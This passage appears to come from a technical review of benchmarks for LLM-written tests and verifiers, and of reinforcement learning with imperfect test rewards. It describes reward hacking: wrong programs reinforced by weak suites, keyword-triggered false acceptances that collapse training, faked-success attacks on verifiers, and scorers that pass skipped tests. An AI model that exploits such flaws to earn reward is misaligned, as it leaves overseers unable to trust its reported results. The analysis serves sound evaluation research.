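UnLeakedTestBench takes its functions from The Stack v2, a large collection of open-source code. To find leaked tests, Huang and colleagues searched the collection for patterns containing each function's name, such as `def test_is_leap` or `assert is_leap` for a function called `is_leap`. The 3,909 functions without a match make up the benchmark. A companion set, PreLeakedTestBench, contains 18,169 functions, including these 3,909.

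A direct comparison understates the gap because the companion set contains both kinds of function. The last column gives estimated scores on the leaked functions alone.

| Average of 12 models, five tests per function | Unleaked functions | Companion set | Leaked functions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid tests | 12.57% | 44.45% | about 53% |
| Line coverage | 45.10% | 55.13% | about 58% |
| Branch coverage | 30.22% | 40.07% | about 43% |

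(The paper's introduction describes the companion set as containing only leaked functions. If that is right, the last column is unnecessary, but the gaps are still large.)

The mutation scores are less reliable. The paper reports 40.21% on the unleaked functions and 50.80% on those plus 1,000 leaked ones. For one model, Gemma 3 4B, the two scores are 20.92% and 41.38%. If every function counts equally, Gemma's mutation score on the leaked functions would have to be 121%, which is impossible.

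Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to memorization, arguing that they collected both sets in the same way. They also checked whether the leaked functions were less complex. Among functions with similar numbers of decision points, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B covered over 55% of branches in the leaked set and about 43% in the unleaked set, so complexity doesn't explain the whole gap.

But the functions may differ in other ways. Developers who publish tests for a function have probably made it easy to test, for instance by keeping it independent of files and network connections. The search by name will also miss tests with unexpected names, and a common name such as `parse` can match a test for an unrelated function. Memorization probably contributes to the gap, but the experiment can't show how much.

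The researchers base a second argument on how well the same models write ordinary code. The correlation between coding ability and the share of valid tests is 0.79 on the unleaked functions and 0.52 on the companion set. They take the lower correlation as a sign that memorization distorts the companion scores. With only 12 models, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Changing the code tests for memorization more directly, because remembered tests may no longer fit. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) reports 79.3% line coverage and 76.1% branch coverage on unmodified programs, and substantially worse tests once the programs change. Memorization would produce this drop, but altered code could also be harder to test for other reasons.

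TAM-Eval tries to avoid contamination by using source files changed in 2025 or later (2024 or later for Java). This is only a partial safeguard, since most of a recently changed file may still be old code.

### SWE-Mutation

Each task in SWE-Mutation comes from a real software issue and has a buggy version of a repository, an official fix and official tests. Of the 800 tasks, 500 are Python tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 300 are in nine other languages. The benchmark has 2,636 mutants of the official fixes.

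An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 produces the mutants in four steps:

1. It limits itself to the files that the official fix changed, and traces which code the official bug-revealing tests execute.
2. It introduces a bug of one of five kinds, based on mistakes that models often make in such tasks.
3. It checks that the mutant compiles and fails at least one of the official tests that reveal the original bug.
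4. A model writes ten test suites for the task. The system ranks the mutants by how many suites they evade, and keeps those in the top half that evaded more than three.

Sun and colleagues score the suites with two main measures:

verified reproduction rate = tasks where the suite fails on the buggy code and passes on the official fix / all tasks

relative detection rate = mutants killed by the new suite but missed by the existing one / mutants missed by the existing suite

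The model repairs an existing suite in one kind of task and writes a suite from scratch in the other. When it writes from scratch, the relative detection rate is an ordinary mutation score pooled over all mutants.

The table shows results for Python test suites that the models wrote from scratch. The models worked in two harnesses (a harness is the software that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands). Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while Claude Code also has tools for editing files.

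| Model | Verified, mini-SWE-agent | Detected, mini-SWE-agent | Verified, Claude Code | Detected, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.80% | 63.70% | 40.40% | 71.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.60% | 37.47% | 28.80% | 38.60% |
| Kimi K2 | 14.60% | 42.59% | 19.20% | 45.12% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 12.40% | 33.33% | 26.80% | 33.21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.20% | 36.15% | 20.40% | 39.09% |

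The abstract highlights DeepSeek-V3.1's rates of 10.20% and 36.15%, which are far from the best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 verified nearly three times as many tasks in the same harness. The models also rank differently on the two measures, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 scores higher than Kimi K2 on verification but lower on detection.

The detection rate, as defined, doesn't require the suite to pass on the official fix, so a suite that always fails would detect every mutant and score 100%. Qwen3-Coder's results suggest that this may matter in practice. In Claude Code, its verified rate more than doubled while its detection rate stayed at 33%. If invalid suites had scored zero, the detection rate would probably have risen too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a valid suite can catch mutants without reproducing the original bug.

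Repairing test suites was easier than writing them. With mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 42.60% verification and 79.30% detection on Python repairs. On repairs in the other nine languages, the rates fell to 33.33% and 58.33%. Tests that involve memory management in C and C++ were particularly difficult.

Sun and colleagues also compared three sources of mutants using suites written from scratch. On average across seven models, the suites detected 71.04% of mutants made by fixed rules, in the style of TestGenEval, and about 55% of mutants that a model wrote after seeing a few examples. They detected only 39.81% of the mutants written by the agent.

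The researchers attribute the drop to more realistic bugs, but part of it comes from step 4, which removes mutants that model-written suites catch easily. Removing them lowers the detection rate whether or not the remaining bugs resemble real ones.

Harder mutants separate the models better. On rule-based mutants, six of the seven models scored between 72% and 76%. On the agent's mutants, the same six ranged from 33% to 64%. Claude's lead doesn't seem to depend on a Claude model having written the mutants. When DeepSeek-V3.1 or Qwen3-Coder wrote them instead, detection rates changed by no more than 1.5 points and the ranking stayed nearly the same.

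### VerifierBench and verifiers that reject everything

SWE-Mutation has one correct program per task, so it can't show whether a suite would reject a different correct solution. VerifierBench has several correct solutions for most tasks. Its 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks: 95 check which tools an agent called and with what arguments, 80 check the agent's interactions or the resulting state of an application, and 47 check changes to code.

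The 4,993 test cases are candidate solutions that the model doesn't see when it writes its verifier. The 1,566 positive cases consist of one reference solution per task and 1,344 valid variants, which differ in presentation or method. The 3,427 negative cases consist of 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 attacks, such as faked signs of success.

Yin and colleagues calculate the share of positive cases accepted and the share of negative cases rejected for each task, then average each over the tasks. The main score is

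acceptance of valid solutions + rejection of wrong solutions − 100,

with both in percent. This is Youden's index, *J*, multiplied by 100, so a verifier that rejects everything scores zero. One that crashes gets no credit for either kind of case, so a score can be negative.

The table shows six of the 19 models that the researchers tested in a common harness called Pi.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Score |
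|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 27.4% | 95.4% | 22.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

All 19 models were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting valid ones. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ranks sixteenth, but it would have ranked third, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, if the benchmark had included only wrong solutions. Measuring only resistance to attacks can mislead in the same way. On the application-state tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the attacks but only 23% of the valid solutions.

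Verifiers that reject every case for their task account for most of the wrong rejections, 88% to 96% in records for nine of the models. In separate runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of its 222 verifiers rejected everything. If the same was true in the main comparison, its other verifiers accepted nearly every valid solution and rejected about 92% of the wrong ones. Few individual verifiers are therefore near the average of 67.4%, because most accept either nearly all valid solutions or none.

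To find out why this happens, the researchers examined 16 of these overly strict verifiers, mostly ones that rejected everything. In one task, an agent had to submit a credit-card application and record why the customer was closing an account. GPT-6 Astra's verifier had a list of permitted tools that omitted a harmless query the task allowed. All nine valid solutions used the query, so the verifier rejected them all. Another verifier counted office items by keyword, but its keywords did not include "headphones".

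The models could test their verifiers before submitting them, but this didn't catch the mistakes. For eight of the 16 verifiers, the model tried only solutions that its mistaken rule allowed. For the other eight, it never got a valid solution to pass but submitted the verifier anyway. The researchers chose these cases to explain known failures, so the cases don't show how common each cause is.

Existing benchmarks have scoring errors. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and excluded 45 because of defects in the original material. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because its scoring program counted skipped tests as passed. Three SWE-bench tasks, among other problems, gave full credit to a report with no test results, so a change that did nothing could pass.

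### The model or the harness?

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, and changing the harness can affect the score as much as changing the model. In SWE-Mutation, moving DeepSeek-V3.1 from mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code doubled its verified reproduction rate. Sun and colleagues found that models often got the indentation wrong when writing long test files through the command line, and that Claude Code's editing tools helped them avoid this. Detection rates changed much less, perhaps because catching a subtle bug depends more on understanding the code than on the tools for editing it.

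In VerifierBench, Claude Code raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 54.0 to 66.2, the highest of all 36 combinations of model and harness. But Codex, OpenAI's own harness, lowered the scores of all four OpenAI models tested in it. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2, a drop about as large as the gap between the first and twelfth models in the common harness. Some verifiers that GPT-5.5 wrote in Codex checked for a particular repair and rejected working alternatives before running them.

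These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the harness, because prompts and reasoning settings also differed and the researchers didn't repeat the runs to measure chance variation. Changing only the reasoning effort between low and high changed GPT-6 Astra's total score by at most 1.3 points. But at high effort, the model used more of the limited number of program runs it had for exploring the task and testing the verifier. In Pi, the number of tasks on which it reached that limit rose from 4 to 77 out of 127.

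## Do stricter tests produce better code models?

At least five projects besides *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* have trained code models on improved tests and compared them with models trained on other tests. He and colleagues used their HardTests collection, and Wang and colleagues used CodeContests+. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generated tests in a similar way. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added tests over several rounds, based on what candidate programs got wrong. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used tests written to break known faulty programs, called RobustTests.

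The model trained with the improved tests scored higher every time, but the tests were rarely the only difference between the two training runs. The scores below are from LiveCodeBench. The projects used different selections of its problems, so scores in different rows aren't comparable.

| Study | Base model | Training problems | Comparison tests | Score, comparison → improved | What else differed |
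|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | About 5,000 | TACO | 36.95% → 39.42% | Acceptance of correct programs |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | From CodeContests | Original CodeContests | 78.6% → 81.2% (medium problems) | Acceptance of correct programs, possibly the problems |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 3,000 per run | TACO | 57.3% → 59.1% | The problems |
| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 18,803, later 21,642 | Their own first tests | 56.0% → 59.7% | Number of problems and tests |
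| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | About 3,300 | CodeContests+ | 65.41% → 67.84% | Possibly the share of invalid tests |

(TACO is an older collection of problems whose test inputs a language model wrote directly.)

Most of these gains are small enough that chance could explain any one of them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, two training runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model could differ by about 2 points. Five results in the same direction are better evidence than any one alone, but a team releasing a new dataset has little reason to publish a comparison in which its own tests produced the worse model.

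### Two ways a stricter suite could help

A weak suite rewards some wrong programs, and training then makes the model more likely to write them. A stricter suite removes those rewards. GRPO learns only from differences in reward among programs sampled for the same problem, so a stricter suite can also give the model something to learn from when the weak suite passed them all.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for a task, three correct and five wrong, and all eight pass a weak suite. Every reward is 1, so every advantage is 0. If a stricter suite accepts only the three correct programs, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the correct programs get an advantage of +1.29 and the wrong ones get −0.77.

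The weak suite did not reinforce the five wrong programs here, because every program in the group had an advantage of zero. A weak suite reinforces wrong programs when it catches some mistakes and misses others. If it accepts six of the eight programs, including three wrong ones, those three get the same advantage of +0.58 as the correct programs. The first explanation of a gain therefore applies to groups where a weak suite accepts some wrong programs and rejects others, and the second to groups where it gives every program the same result.

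Stricter tests don't always produce more groups with a split. If each program passes independently with probability *p*, a group of eight contains both passes and failures with probability

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

On an easy task, a stricter suite might lower the pass rate from 95% to 60%, which raises this probability from 34% to 98%. On a hard task, it might lower the pass rate from 10% to 2%, which reduces the probability from 57% to 15%. The second explanation therefore predicts gains mainly from tasks the model seemed to have mastered.

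The training method also matters. Wang and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both used DAPO, which discards groups without a split. A weak suite therefore reduces the range of tasks the model learns from, but doesn't fill the training batches with groups that provide no training signal. To separate the two explanations, one could train on both suites with equal numbers of split groups and see whether the gain remains.

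### HardTests

HardTests has 26,600 contest problems. For each one, GPT-4o produced up to three kinds of input:

- ten small inputs that it wrote directly
- larger random inputs from a program that it wrote, with separate programs for each possible answer if the problem has only a few, such as yes and no
- inputs from programs designed to defeat particular slow or careless solutions

GPT-4o also wrote a program to discard illegal inputs and checkers for the 25.4% of problems where comparing output text isn't enough. The expected outputs came from human solutions. Generating the tests cost an average of $0.23 per problem.

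One contest problem shows why the third kind of input is necessary. The task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes up in a row of up to 100,000 heights. A slow program that tries every starting point in turn still finishes in time on random heights, because each walk soon ends. It times out on steadily falling heights, where every walk continues to the end of the row. Slow programs are a common problem with models. Of the wrong programs from three language models, 30.0% ran out of time, compared with 14.9% of the wrong human submissions.

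He et al. compared the tests using programs from the three models on 1,253 problems and human submissions on 800 problems. The table lists precision, followed by *a*, the share of correct programs accepted. Both are averages over difficulty levels.

| Programs written by | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0%, 79.0% | 51.6%, 86.0% | 79.2%, 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2%, 78.9% | 61.8%, 89.6% | 81.5%, 95.4% |
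| GPT-4o | 87.8%, 75.4% | 84.7%, 89.0% | 93.2%, 96.5% |
| People | 81.5%, 80.8% | 77.9%, 86.3% | 79.1%, 93.0% |

The difference is largest for weak models on hard problems. In the hardest group, TACO's tests let through 4.6 wrong programs by the 7-billion-parameter model for every correct one that passes, while HardTests lets through 0.8. On human submissions, TACO has slightly better precision than HardTests.

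HardTests also accepts more correct programs in every row. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to divide two numbers to within 0.001. TACO compares the output with the stored answer as text, so it rejects a correct program that prints a different number of decimals.

For reinforcement learning, the team trained Qwen3-4B twice with GRPO, using the same problems and settings, once with each collection's tests. It then took the checkpoint with the best validation reward from the first 100 steps of each run and tested it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

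A separate experiment used rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on answers it generated and a test suite selected. The team sampled five answers from Qwen3-4B for each problem and kept 4,989 problems where at least one answer passed HardTests and at least one failed. It then fine-tuned the model on one answer per problem, choosing a passing one, a failing one, or one at random.

In the table, pass@1 is the chance that one attempt solves a problem, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts does.

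| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before further training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Reinforcement learning, TACO tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| Reinforcement learning, HardTests | 39.42% | 64.76% |
| Fine-tuned on passing answers | 36.00% | 60.00% |
| Fine-tuned on random answers | 32.75% | 57.14% |
| Fine-tuned on failing answers | 34.00% | 54.92% |

Reinforcement learning with HardTests improved pass@1 by less than a point over the original model, while training with TACO's tests lowered it. The difference in pass@10 is larger, equivalent to solving 68 of the 105 problems instead of 60. The model trained on HardTests can solve more kinds of problem, but it is not much more reliable.

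This comparison holds the problems and the training method fixed, so it is a good way to check whether better tests help. It can't show that stricter tests help, because on most of the programs that models write, TACO's tests are more likely than HardTests to reject correct programs as well as to accept wrong ones. Some of the gain may come from correct programs that pass HardTests but fail TACO's tests.

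Rejection sampling lowered pass@1 in all three runs. Training on passing answers lowered it less than training on failing ones and improved pass@10, so it helps to know which answers are correct. But HardTests sorted the answers for all three runs, and the experiment did not include a weaker suite for comparison. The random answers included both passing and failing ones, yet the model trained on them had a lower pass@1 than either of the others, which suggests that differences of one or two points on these 105 problems can be noise.

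### Replacing tests that reject correct programs

The original CodeContests tests reject nearly all submissions, including correct ones, for thousands of problems, so switching to CodeContests+ corrects many wrong rejections.

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning examples, then trained it with DAPO on each set of tests. A program received a reward of +1 if it passed every test and −1 otherwise. Training with the new tests raised the LiveCodeBench score from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones, averaged over 15 answers per problem.

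If the original tests fail every program for a task, DAPO drops the task. A model trained with those tests may therefore have learned from far fewer tasks, which could explain the gain even if the new tests caught no additional bugs.

The paper also describes the training problems in two different ways. According to one passage, both runs used the same problems. According to another, the comparison was between training on a high-quality subset of CodeContests+, where the tests accept at least 90% of correct programs and reject at least 90% of wrong ones, and training on the original CodeContests. If the second description is right, the choice of problems also favoured the new tests.

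### When the training problems change too

Klear-CodeTest covers 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each. A model writes programs that generate 80 ordinary inputs and 20 extreme ones per problem. Klear-CodeTest keeps an input if two human solutions give the same output within the time and memory limits. If too many inputs fail, the model gets the error messages and revises its programs, up to three times.

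Fu and colleagues report that their tests have a "true positive rate" of 91.4% and reject 87.8% of wrong programs, compared with 89.1% and 84.3% for the generated tests in CodeContests. But they label a program correct only if it passes CodeContests' public tests, its generated tests and their own. Every correct program therefore passes all three suites, so the true positive rate should be 100% for each.

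The published "true positive rates" look like precision. Suppose that 56.8% of DeepSeek-V3's programs are correct and that every suite accepts all of the correct ones. The published rejection rates then imply precisions of 71.6%, 89.5% and 91.8% for the three suites, which exactly match the published "true positive rates". The evaluation therefore does not measure wrong rejections. If a Klear-CodeTest test wrongly rejects a correct program, the evaluation counts the program as wrong and the rejection as a success.

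For the training comparison, the team randomly drew 16 tests per problem from its own collection and 16 from the existing tests. The number of tests was therefore equal, but the rejection rates were measured on the full suites, not on these samples. The problem sets also differed, because the team removed the problems that Qwen3-4B never solved according to each set of tests, then kept 3,000 for each run. Stricter tests remove more of the hardest problems, so the two runs may have differed in difficulty.

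After 65 steps of DAPO, the model improved from 54.1% to 57.3% with the existing tests and to 59.1% with the new ones. Training with the existing tests therefore produced nearly two-thirds of the improvement achieved with the new ones. The two trained models scored almost equally on easy problems, but the one trained with the new tests scored 2.6 points higher on medium problems and 1.5 points higher on hard ones.

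EvolveCoder changes both the problems and the tests. Ruan and colleagues collected 75,084 problems from five datasets and removed near-duplicates, which left 30,437. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote these as harder problems with about 20 tests each. Eight open models then wrote eight programs per problem, and the results of these 64 programs guided three further rounds of test writing. Each round used two methods:

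1. The test writer saw the two programs that passed the most tests and three whose results differed most from one another, and looked for cases that the current tests missed.
2. It saw five programs with the same or nearly the same results, and had to write tests that at least one of them passed and at least one failed.

The pipeline discards a test if fewer than 10% of the 64 programs pass it, because such a test is probably wrong. It also discards a problem if fewer than five tests remain or more than 60 programs pass them all.

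These rules can't reliably recognize invalid tests. The 10% rule would keep S3's mistaken test for 2100 if at least 10% of the programs made B1's mistake, and the test would satisfy the second method because B1 passes it and the correct function fails. On a hard problem, the 10% rule could also remove a valid test that few programs pass. The share of programs passing the whole suite fell from 43.80% to 31.22% over the rounds, but the drop doesn't show how many of the newly rejected programs were wrong. The researchers acknowledge that a lower pass rate alone doesn't prove that the tests improved.

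They trained Qwen3-4B separately on the data from each round, with GRPO and groups of eight.

| Training data | Problems | Tests per problem | Average score on four benchmarks | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.8 | 54.2 |
| First tests | 18,803 | 10.8 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| Round 1 | 20,867 | 20.9 | 47.2 | 57.2 |
| Round 2 | 21,412 | 28.4 | 48.5 | 59.6 |
| Round 3 | 21,642 | 35.0 | 49.0 | 59.7 |

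The paper's headline gain of 4.2 points is the difference between the last model and the untrained one. The first tests account for 1.8 points, and the later rounds for the other 2.4. Scores rose steadily over four trainings, which is harder to attribute to chance than a gain in a single comparison.

The later runs also had up to 15% more problems and more than three times as many tests. New tests can bring back a problem that the pipeline had discarded because nearly every program passed, which is the second explanation applied to a whole dataset. A run with 35 ordinary tests per problem would show whether it matters that the test writer studied the candidate programs.

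### Same problems, same number of tests

Zhang and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of test strictness, because their comparisons all use the same problems, about 40 tests per problem, and Qwen3-32B trained with GRPO.

To write the tests, a language model first produces faulty programs for each problem. The team keeps those that pass some of the existing tests and fail others, one for each pattern of failures. A model then receives batches of these programs and writes tests to make them fail. A validator checks the inputs, a reference solution supplies the expected outputs, and each test must make at least one faulty program fail. Finally, the system groups tests that fail similar programs and picks representatives from each group.

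In the paper's main comparison, the model trained on RobustTests scored 68.39%, and the one trained on CodeContests+ scored 65.41%. But only the RobustTests model also earned partial rewards. Further experiments separate the effect of the tests from that of the partial rewards.

| Training tests | Reward only for passing everything | Reward for partial passes too |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.41% | 66.30% |
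| RobustTests without the validator | 66.02% | 67.21% |
| RobustTests | 67.84% | 68.39% |

With the stricter reward, the new tests add 2.4 points, but leaving out the validator removes 1.8 of those points. Faulty-program tests are therefore of little use unless the invalid ones are also removed.

Choosing varied tests mattered about as much as writing new ones. A varied selection without the new tests scored 66.91%, and new tests without the varied selection scored 66.82%. More elaborate generators did not help by themselves. The team's version of the HardTests method scored 65.25%, slightly below the 65.75% for tests that a model wrote directly and then corrected with a reference solution.

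The new tests more likely helped by rewarding fewer incorrect solutions than by increasing the spread of rewards. The team kept only problems that Qwen3-32B solved in between 20% and 90% of ten attempts, as judged by the older CodeContests+ tests. At those pass rates, at least 57% of groups of eight attempts would already contain both passes and failures, which left less room to increase the spread.

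Comparing RobustTests with CodeContests+ still doesn't fully isolate the effect of strictness, because the two may contain different shares of invalid tests. The validator rejected about 30% of the raw tests, and a manual check found that about 10% of those it accepted were invalid too. If that many invalid tests were spread evenly, almost no correct program would pass a suite of 40, so they must be concentrated on certain problems or reject only some correct programs. A cleaner experiment would keep the tasks fixed and add only valid tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* attempts roughly this by comparing MBPP with MBPP+.

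### A measure of variety

Zhang and colleagues propose a measure called Test case Space Polarization (TSP) to predict which tests will be useful before anybody pays for training. For *N* tests and *M* faulty programs,

TSP = −(1/*M*) × Σ (*n*ₛ/*N*) log₂(*n*ₛ/*N*).

The paper describes *n*ₛ as the number of times a test *s* occurs. The formula is only informative if tests that exactly the same programs fail count as the same test, since otherwise *N* different tests would always give a sum of log₂ *N*. On that reading, TSP is the entropy of the failure patterns, divided by the number of faulty programs. It is zero if the same programs fail every test, and it grows as the patterns become more varied.

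For example, correct tests for 1900, 2000, 2100 and 2400 produce three patterns on the four wrong leap-year programs B1, B2, B3 and M1, because the tests for 1900 and 2100 both break B1 and M1. The entropy is 1.5 bits, so TSP is 1.5/4 = 0.375. If S3's mistaken test for 2100 replaces the correct one, it breaks B2 and B3, which is a new pattern. TSP then rises to 2/4 = 0.5, even though the suite now rejects the correct function.

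RobustTests scored 7% higher on TSP than CodeContests+, and suites with higher TSP generally produced better models. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from only a handful of suites. The team also selected tests for RobustTests based on their varied failure patterns, which partly explains its high TSP.

### Rewarding partial passes

The partial reward, which the paper calls a stepwise dense reward, is 1.1 for passing every test and −0.1 for passing none. Any other program receives 0.1 times the fraction of tests it passes, so passing 30 of 40 tests gives 0.075.

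Partial rewards can compensate for an invalid test. Suppose three correct programs pass 39 of 40 tests, failing only the invalid one, and five wrong programs pass 30. If only a full pass counts, all eight earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With partial rewards, the correct programs earn 0.0975 and the wrong ones 0.075. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, this small difference produces advantages of +1.29 and −0.77, the same as a perfect suite would produce.

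The results fit this account. Partial rewards added 0.6 points with the validated RobustTests and 1.2 points without the validator, where more invalid tests remained. Changing the partial reward from 0.05 to 0.20 made little difference, but setting it to zero caused a clear drop. This would be expected if much of the benefit comes from groups where no program passes every test, because GRPO largely cancels the size of the reward in those groups.

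The same arithmetic can also reward wrong programs. Suppose four of a model's leap-year programs return True for every year and the other four are copies of B1. Under S2, each of the first four passes two of the four tests, and each copy of B1 passes three. All eight programs are wrong, but each copy of B1 gets an advantage of +1, the same as a correct program would get in a group with four correct and four wrong answers. B1 may be a useful step towards the right function. But if the model never learns the century rule, training will have made it more likely to write B1.

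## What do wrongly accepted programs do to training?

A wrongly accepted program gets the same reward as a correct one. How much this harms training depends on how often the suite accepts wrong programs compared with correct ones, and on whether the same wrong program passes every time the model writes it.

### The advantage of a correct program

Suppose a suite accepts a correct program with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *f*, and a share *p* of the model's programs are wrong. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is *a* for correct programs and *f* for wrong ones. The group mean that GRPO subtracts cancels out of the difference, which leaves only the division by the standard deviation, σ. In large groups,

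expected advantage of a correct program − expected advantage of a wrong one = (*a* − *f*) / σ,

where σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)) and *q* = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pf* is the overall pass rate.

The numerator is Youden's index, *J*. For the group of eight leap-year programs (four correct, two copies of B1 and two of B2), *J* is 1 for S2, which favoured the correct programs; 0 for S1, from which the model learned nothing; and −1/2 for S3, which favoured the wrong programs. Under S3, the difference in advantage is −0.5/0.43, or about −1.15.

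Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this to the whole course of training. In the simplest version of their model, the share of wrong programs changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate. As long as the model writes both correct and wrong programs, every factor except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* sets the direction. Wrong programs die out if *J* is above zero and take over if it is below zero. At exactly zero, training has no systematic effect. Rad and colleagues call this a phase transition. The last factor also makes training slow on tasks where nearly all the programs are right or nearly all are wrong.

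According to the equation, errors in the rewards change how fast the model learns but not the end result, as long as *J* stays positive. The researchers estimate that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the computation needed to reach a given accuracy.

They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with randomly altered rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report some of the scores in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. The score was 20.8 with accurate rewards. With *J* at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Training was limited, so these scores don't show whether the runs with altered rewards would eventually have caught up.

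The formula suggests why false acceptances did more harm in that experiment. Suppose 15% of the programs are correct. A suite with *a* = 0.3 and *f* = 0 has the same *J* as one with *a* = 1 and *f* = 0.7, but the first gives correct programs a lead of 1.45 in expected advantage and the second gives them 0.69. In groups of eight, the leads are about 0.75 and 0.61. When correct programs are rare, a reward that only they can earn is very informative, even if they often fail to receive it.

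The prediction for *J* = 0 has a known exception. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark.

### When the same bug always passes

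The theory treats each acceptance as an independent random event, but a test suite normally gives the same program the same result every time. Suppose we add just one test to S1, which checks that 2000 returns True. The new suite accepts the correct function and B1 but rejects B2. In the same group of eight, *a* is 1, *f* is 1/2 and *J* is 0.5, so the theory predicts that both bugs will disappear.

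The correct programs and the copies of B1 get an advantage of +0.58, and only B2 gets a negative one. Once B2 disappears, every program passes, so *f* rises to 1, *J* falls to 0 and learning stops. If the shares of correct programs and copies of B1 have grown in proportion, a third of the programs are still wrong.

Training could also end worse, with the model writing only B1, even though *J* was positive when training began. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of correct solution earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start tends to crowd out the others. A bug that always passes earns the same reward as a correct solution, so B1 could crowd out correct programs in the same way if the model starts out writing it more often than them.

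### Random errors and recurring errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the effect of random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and based each program's reward on the share of the problem's three tests it passed. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random, with a fixed probability, whether to reverse all the test results for its whole group of programs.

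In Plesner and colleagues' study, the average reward on 90 held-out problems was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. Zhang cites the study as showing that training tolerates up to 15% noise with little loss. But Plesner and colleagues claim no threshold, because their 95% interval at 20% noise includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

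Training can still work with this noise because reversing a whole group's results only turns each advantage *A* into −*A*. If that happens with probability *r*, the average over many visits is (1 − 2*r*)*A*. At 20% noise, the average advantage keeps its sign and 60% of its size. Noise that affects programs in a group separately seems to do more damage. At 10% noise, the best score was 0.864 when the researchers reversed the results of individual programs and 0.891 when they reversed whole groups, although the first figure comes from only two runs.

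Plesner and colleagues point out that these experiments don't model persistent blind spots. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a similar objection to an earlier claim that training tolerates 40% random errors, since practical checkers are usually deterministic. In its experiments, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, wrong answers from the model itself replaced the reference answers to mathematics problems. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. These wrong answers resemble S3's mistaken test for 2100, which rewards a bug that the model already produces.

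In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and recurring errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. Because a program can check every answer exactly, they could insert errors of their choice into the rewards and still measure true accuracy.

| Error in the rewards | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random rejection or random acceptance, at 20% or 50% | Slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
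| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every correct answer written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

When the checker accepted answers close to the right number, the false acceptance rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned a reward, so the model had little to learn from, as in the leap-year example once B2 was gone.

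The two keywords had different effects because the model behaved differently when it used them. It put "Certainly" in front of otherwise normal working, but with "python" it wrote something that looked like code and made up the output. To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues take the answers that contain a trigger and average the advantages those answers would get from a perfect checker. Common triggers with a negative average led to collapse, and those with a positive average usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to disappear before they did any harm.

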